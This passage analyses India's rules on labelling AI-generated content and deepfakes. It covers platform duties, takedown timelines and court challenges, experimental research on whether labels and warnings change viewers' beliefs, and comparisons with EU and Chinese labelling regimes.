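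The government gave a better answer on over-labelling. The exemptions in the adopted definition let a user honestly answer "no" when asked whether a colour-corrected wedding video is AI-generated, but they don't help if the platform's detector flags the video anyway.

WITNESS says that the rules give such a user no way to challenge the mistake. Older parts of the IT Rules do provide some help by requiring platforms to have grievance officers, who now have seven days to deal with most complaints, and by letting users appeal to a central government forum. But seven days is a long time for a news video that people will mostly watch on the first day. The older rules also require large platforms to notify users when they block content on their own initiative, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*, but this duty doesn't apply to a wrong label because labeling a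 video doesn't block it.

The cost to platforms is harder to judge. WITNESS called the burden unrealistic but did not estimate it. The rule exempts small services, but it defines size by users rather than revenue, so an Indian company with modest revenue could have the same duties as Meta. The final rules took effect for all covered platforms ten days after publication.

The last objection was that only Parliament could create duties like these. MeitY relied on section 87 of the IT Act, which lets the government make rules to carry out the Act, including guidelines for intermediaries. WITNESS replied that such rules are valid only within the limits of the Act. The Centre for Internet and Society had made a similar argument about the original 2021 Rules, in a section of its comments headed "Ultra Vires the IT Act" (beyond the powers the Act gives). DeepStrat's *India's Draft SGI Rules* lists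 constitutional validity among the objections in three submissions on the 2025 draft.

The courts have taken such arguments seriously before. According to Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026), they suspended parts of the Rules that governed digital news media, and the Madras High Court feared that government oversight would take away the media's independence. But those orders were provisional and concerned control of the press. Asking users for a declaration looks like ordinary due diligence. The compulsory check is more open to challenge, because Section 79 protects companies for carrying material they did not choose, which is very different from requiring them to examine all of it before publication.

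### What the February 2026 rules kept and added

MeitY kept the declaration, the technical check and the platform's label. The main relief for platforms was the narrower definition, which reduced the amount of content that needs a label.

It also added a duty that was not in the public draft. Companies whose services let people make or share synthetic content must use technical measures to stop users from making or sharing any that breaks the law. WITNESS objected that this covers every Indian law. Software can match uploads to known images of child abuse fairly reliably, but it cannot determine whether a satirical video is defamatory. WITNESS wanted the filters limited to material like known child abuse images, with notice to users and a way to contest mistakes. It also objected to a new provision that allows a company to disclose a user's identity to a complainant, and asked that a court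 authorise this first.

The same notification gave platforms three hours, instead of 36, to obey a court or government removal order, as Thyagarajan (2026) reported in *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content; takedown timelines reduced*. It also changed rule 4(4), under which large platforms previously had only to "endeavour" to find copies of removed material automatically. They must now block anything "exactly identical", according to Sinha (2026) in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, against 41,357 in the previous six months. The company attributes most of the rise to automated compliance rather than a matching rise in orders, according to Zahra H (2026) in *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh*. The youth wing of the opposition Congress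 party has asked the Delhi High Court to strike down rule 4(4). It alleges that Meta's system blocks lawful posts with the name or photograph of the party's leader Rahul Gandhi, as Jha (2026) reported in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*. LiveLaw (2026) has brought its own challenge over two reels about Supreme Court proceedings. On 3 December Meta's lawyers argued that the Youth Congress should have used the grievance procedure first, and the judges listed its case for 18 January, according to Biswas (2026) in *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*. These figures and lawsuits concern removal rather than labels, and a victory for either petitioner against rule 4(4) would leave rule 4(1A) in place.

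The three-hour limit, the labels and the metadata that Prasada listed in his Lok Sabha reply on 6 August 2026 had all been in force since 20 February. According to IANS, the reply described what intermediaries "are now required" to do. Some news reports that August, which stemmed from the reply, gave the impression that the government was proposing new duties on deepfakes.

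## Do the government's reasons support the rules?

MeitY gave its reasons in an explanatory note that accompanied the October 2025 draft. Vaishnaw added his own the same day, and the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, defended the plan a day later. Taken together, their case has six steps:

1. Generative AI makes "convincing falsehoods", which people use to mislead the public, damage reputations, influence elections and commit fraud.
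2. Viewers often cannot tell these fakes from real recordings.
3. A label lets viewers judge for themselves.
4. AI companies and platforms are best placed to attach the label.
5. The existing rules gave no clear basis for requiring one.
6. Labels leave room for innovation, because they inform people without banning anything.

The account of the harms comes from the note, which ThePrint's *Govt proposes tighter rules for AI-content, deepfakes* (2025) quoted along with Vaishnaw's remark, "It is important that users know what they are seeing." Krishnan made the argument about innovation. According to Rediff's *Creators told not to restrict AI content, only to label it* (2025), he said the government was asking only for a label, and people could then decide whether an item was "good, bad, or whatever".

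The claim about the legal basis is correct, since no earlier rule required labels. The rest of the case is less certain.

### The harms

There are many Indian examples. Outlook Business (2025) lists a promotional deepfake of Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman from August 2025. Misleading advertisements showed the spiritual leader Sadhguru under arrest, and the Delhi High Court ordered Google to remove them. The actors Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan sued YouTube and Google for 40 million rupees over alleged deepfakes, according to ThePrint. During the 2024 general election, fake videos showed the actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticising Modi. Political parties also use the technology, and Deepfake Watch's *India’s deepfake rules collide with BJP’s AI posts* (2025) pointed to the ruling party's own AI posts.

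These cases show that the harm is real, but not how common it is. Press reports of the note listed kinds of harm without totals. The evidence on elections is especially weak, because a fake can spread widely during a campaign without changing anyone's vote. Chambers links the draft to the Election Commission's concern about large-scale misinformation in earlier elections, but much misinformation doesn't involve AI.

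Most of the conduct was also already unlawful, and in November 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha that deepfakes were "another form of misinformation" (Rajya Sabha, 2024). Mondaq also lists criminal provisions on organised cybercrime and false information, and data protection fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees. The false information provision fits poorly, because it concerns what people tell public servants, but fraud, impersonation and defamation were illegal regardless of that provision.

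Labels do almost nothing to help victims of fake intimate images. A woman whose face has been put on a naked body is humiliated even if every viewer knows the picture is fake. She needs platforms to remove it, and the 2021 Rules already gave them 24 hours to act on a complaint about nudity or "artificially morphed images".

The better argument for labels is that they can warn people when they first watch a fake, whereas a takedown or a prosecution comes after they have seen it. This helps against frauds and forged speeches, which work by deceiving the viewer. The argument holds only if people cannot spot the fakes themselves and do pay attention to the label.

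### Whether people can tell

The first claim holds up fairly well. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) filmed an actor playing a local official who admits to taking a bribe, then made a deepfake by swapping in another man's face. In their second experiment, 39 Americans watched the real video and 37 watched the deepfake, all without a warning. Participants rated how likely it was that their video was a deepfake, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). The real video scored 0.33 on average and the deepfake 0.27, both close to the midpoint, "impossible to say". The groups were small, but they showed no sign of being able to tell the two videos apart.

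Other studies found more mixed results. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites an experiment in which viewers detected 71% of lower-quality deepfakes but 24% of high-quality ones. In *Is this real?*, people distinguished real videos from deepfakes rather well, while one detection algorithm performed near chance.

The quality of the fake seems to explain much of the difference, and generators have improved since the older tests. According to Clark and Lewandowsky's review of the field, people are also overconfident, do worse on small phone screens, and are less likely to spot a deepfake when they agree with its content. The effect of screen size is a particular concern in India, where most people go online by phone.

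### What a label does to viewers

The closest test of a plain "AI-generated" label is in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), which reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels. In the first experiment, the "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which is a small effect. A label calling the image manipulated reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations.

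The "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post. The estimated change was −0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and −0.07 in the second, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. People share things for many reasons besides believing them. The result weakens MeitY's case for labels, because MeitY was concerned in its note about deepfakes "going viral".

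Clark and Lewandowsky tested a much blunter warning, telling some viewers before the bribery video that it had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake". In the second experiment, 32 of the 37 people who saw the deepfake without a warning judged the official guilty because of the video, compared with 16 of the 34 who were warned. In a control group whose version had the incriminating words obscured, 5 of 48 did. The warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's effect.

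Some of those 16 may have doubted the warning, but disbelief does not explain the whole result. In the first experiment, 52 people saw the warning and agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of them still relied on the video to find the official guilty. The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation. The official was fictional, so participants may have treated the confession as part of the story they had to judge.

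*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with larger samples. In two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, a deepfake video showed a witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning made viewers less likely to think him guilty, but they still thought him guiltier than people who had not seen the video.

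MeitY's label would probably have less effect than these warnings. Spearing and colleagues showed their warnings alone on the screen for at least five seconds and told viewers that the content was "likely to be false". An Indian label only has to say that the content is synthetic, and viewers see it alongside everything else in the feed.

A label can also reduce belief in true content. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, American and British participants doubted labelled headlines even when the headlines were accurate or written by a person. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment on a representative sample of British adults, also found that labels made content seem less accurate, although they did not change support for the policies described. Both studies used text, which the February 2026 rules do not cover, and Wittenberg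 and colleagues used only misleading images. An accurate AI reconstruction of an accident would probably lose credibility in the same way, but this remains an open question.

None of these experiments took place in India, and attitudes to AI differ between countries. The headline study cites research in which Americans disapproved of people posting AI-generated content, while Mexicans and Brazilians approved. The effect on belief may well run in the same direction in India, but there is little reason to expect it to be the same size.

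### People who mean to deceive

A fraudster can choose a tool that adds no label, remove the label or lie to the platform. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports on focus groups with 18 non-experts from the EU and the United States, some of whom pointed out that criminals could use custom tools that insert no metadata. Nishith Desai Associates (2025) wanted MeitY to regulate the people responsible for harmful content, and noted that the draft set no penalty for a user who made a false declaration.

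The best reply is that labels can help without stopping every deceiver. They cover content from the tools that most people use, and once viewers expect a label on ordinary AI content, they can be more suspicious of content without one. Many misleading images also start in mainstream tools. One that Wittenberg and colleagues used came from Midjourney, a popular commercial image generator. A label attached there might have stayed with the image as others shared it.

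The first half of this reply is sound, but the second half is doubtful. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 realistic items: 800 genuine recordings, 180 harmless synthetic ones and 20 deceptive fakes. Overall, 2% of the items are deceptive. If the 180 harmless synthetic items get labels and the 20 fakes do not, 20 of the 820 unlabelled items are deceptive, or 2.4%.

The unlabelled items would look far more trustworthy, because only 2.4% of them would be synthetic, down from 20%. But each one would be slightly more likely than before to be a deceptive fake, so a viewer who took the missing label as a sign of honesty would be worse off.

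But if half the deceivers carelessly used ordinary apps and left the label on, only 10 of the 810 unlabelled items would be deceptive, or about 1.2%. In this example, labels must reach at least four of the 20 fakes for the unlabelled items to be safer than the whole feed was before labelling. More generally, unlabelled content becomes safer only if a deceptive fake is more likely than the average item to get a label. The government's case most needs an estimate of how many Indian deceivers are that careless, but neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan offered one in his reported remarks.

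The platform's own check could add labels that deceivers leave off, though it would miss some fakes and wrongly flag some genuine videos. The check also cannot help with a genuine old video posted with a false caption, because such a video needs no label.

When some items are labelled, people tend to trust the unlabelled ones more, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Spearing and colleagues cite evidence for it, but also studies in which warnings about AI made people trust everything less, including true information. The government wants neither outcome. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a false warning on the genuine bribery video made viewers more likely to think it was a deepfake. A politician caught on camera could exploit that by claiming a real recording is fake.

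All this weakens the case for labels but does not defeat it. After hearing about labelling errors, many people in the focus groups still wanted labels, and a few said that an imperfect system was better than none. Their view is reasonable if viewers learn that unlabelled content may still be AI-generated, but the government said little about how viewers would learn this.

### Who attaches the label, and what it costs them

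Krishnan later argued that the duties would fall on makers of tools such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and on social media platforms, because these are large technology firms that know how to carry them out, according to Outlook Business' *AI Labelling Rules Nearing Finalisation*. This is persuasive for those firms, since a company that generates an image knows it is synthetic and can mark it at once, while a platform receiving the file has to guess whether it is. But the draft's toolmaker rule had no size threshold, so it also covered small developers without the resources of a large firm.

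Officials also described a narrower duty than the one in the draft. Unnamed sources told the news agency PTI that the obligation would begin when someone posted a video for others to see. That is the platform's duty under rule 4(1A), but rule 3(3) also required the toolmaker to mark every synthetic item, including those the user never shared.

In October Krishnan said that users would share responsibility with AI companies and platforms, but under the draft users only had to declare whether their uploads were AI-generated, while companies bore the legal risk.

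His claim that labelling bans nothing was nearly true for users in October 2025, because they could post any lawful synthetic content as long as it carried a label. It became less accurate with the February 2026 rules. According to Freshfields, these ban false documents, obscene material and content relating to explosives, arms or ammunition, as well as deceptive portrayals. Much of this was already illegal, but the weapons clause could apply to a lawful film scene if companies read it broadly.

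Even a rule that only requires labels harms honest users if audiences trust labelled work less. A teacher who makes an accurate historical video with AI would lose some of her viewers' trust because other people have used AI for fraud. Krishnan treated the label as neutral information, but the experiments suggest that viewers don't.

### Informing, tracing and liability

MeitY described the draft as a legal basis for "labelling, traceability, and accountability". These are separate aims, and the reasons for one do not automatically support the others. The draft's provisions divide roughly among the three aims as follows.

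| Draft provision | Aim | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 3(3)(a), label | Informing viewers | The toolmaker marks the item as synthetic |
| Rule 3(3)(a), identifier | Tracing origin | The mark points to the company whose tool made the item |
| Rule 3(3)(b) | Informing and tracing | The toolmaker must not enable removal of the mark |
| Rule 4(1A)(a) to (c) | Informing viewers | Large platforms ask, check and label |
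| Rule 4(1A), proviso and Explanation | Assigning liability | Platforms that knowingly allow breaches fail in their due diligence |
| Rule 2(1A) | Liability and some tracing | Existing rules on unlawful information, including tracing a message's first sender, cover synthetic content |
| Proviso to rule 3(1)(b) | Limiting liability | Platforms that remove prohibited content keep their protection |

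Nearly everything Vaishnaw and Krishnan said in public was about informing viewers, but the harms in the note are at least as strong a reason for tracing and removal. A victim of fraud, for example, wants the police to find the fraudster, and the identifier alone is not enough for that.

The government could have written a more precise rule by treating tracing and informing viewers as separate aims. Investigators can read hidden metadata, so tracing doesn't require a mark that viewers can see. Viewers need to know that a video is synthetic, but rarely which app made it. Nishith Desai Associates proposed a similar division, with visible or audible labels for high-risk content and only machine-readable metadata for the rest. The firm also warned that people would learn to ignore labels if everything carried one.

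AZB & Partners (2025) argued that the definition had a similar mismatch, because the note was about harm and deception but the draft covered content based on how it was made. Wittenberg and colleagues likewise distinguish labels about process from labels about harm. MeitY cited harm to justify its rule but required a label about process. The defence of this choice is that a toolmaker cannot know what a user intends.

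### China and the European Union

China and the EU had both decided to require labels before MeitY published its draft. The EU's reasoning was very close to MeitY's. In the preamble to the AI Act of 2024, EU lawmakers wrote that people find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic content from authentic content, and they named manipulation, fraud and impersonation among the risks.

The EU's rules separate the aims more than India's do. Article 50 requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. Anyone who uses such a system to make a deepfake must "disclose that the content has been artificially generated or manipulated", as Clark and Lewandowsky quote it. Evident satire and art need only a disclosure that does not spoil the work. Article 50 does not require platforms to check every upload. The Act as passed set 2 August 2026 as the starting date,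 but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market more time to add the machine-readable mark.

China's labelling measures are closer to the Indian draft. The country's internet regulator and three other agencies issued them in March 2025, and they took effect that September. They require visible or audible labels as well as metadata, and platforms must check what users upload. They also support tracing more directly, through a record-keeping rule. A company may give a user content without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the company must keep a record for at least six months.

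Chinese platforms also have a choice of wording that Indian ones lack. They label a file as synthetic if its metadata shows that it is, as possibly synthetic if only the user says so, and as suspected synthetic if the platform has only found signs of AI. MeitY's draft provided for a single notice stating that the content was synthetic, so a platform with an uncertain detector result would have had to either claim more than it knew or publish the video without a label.
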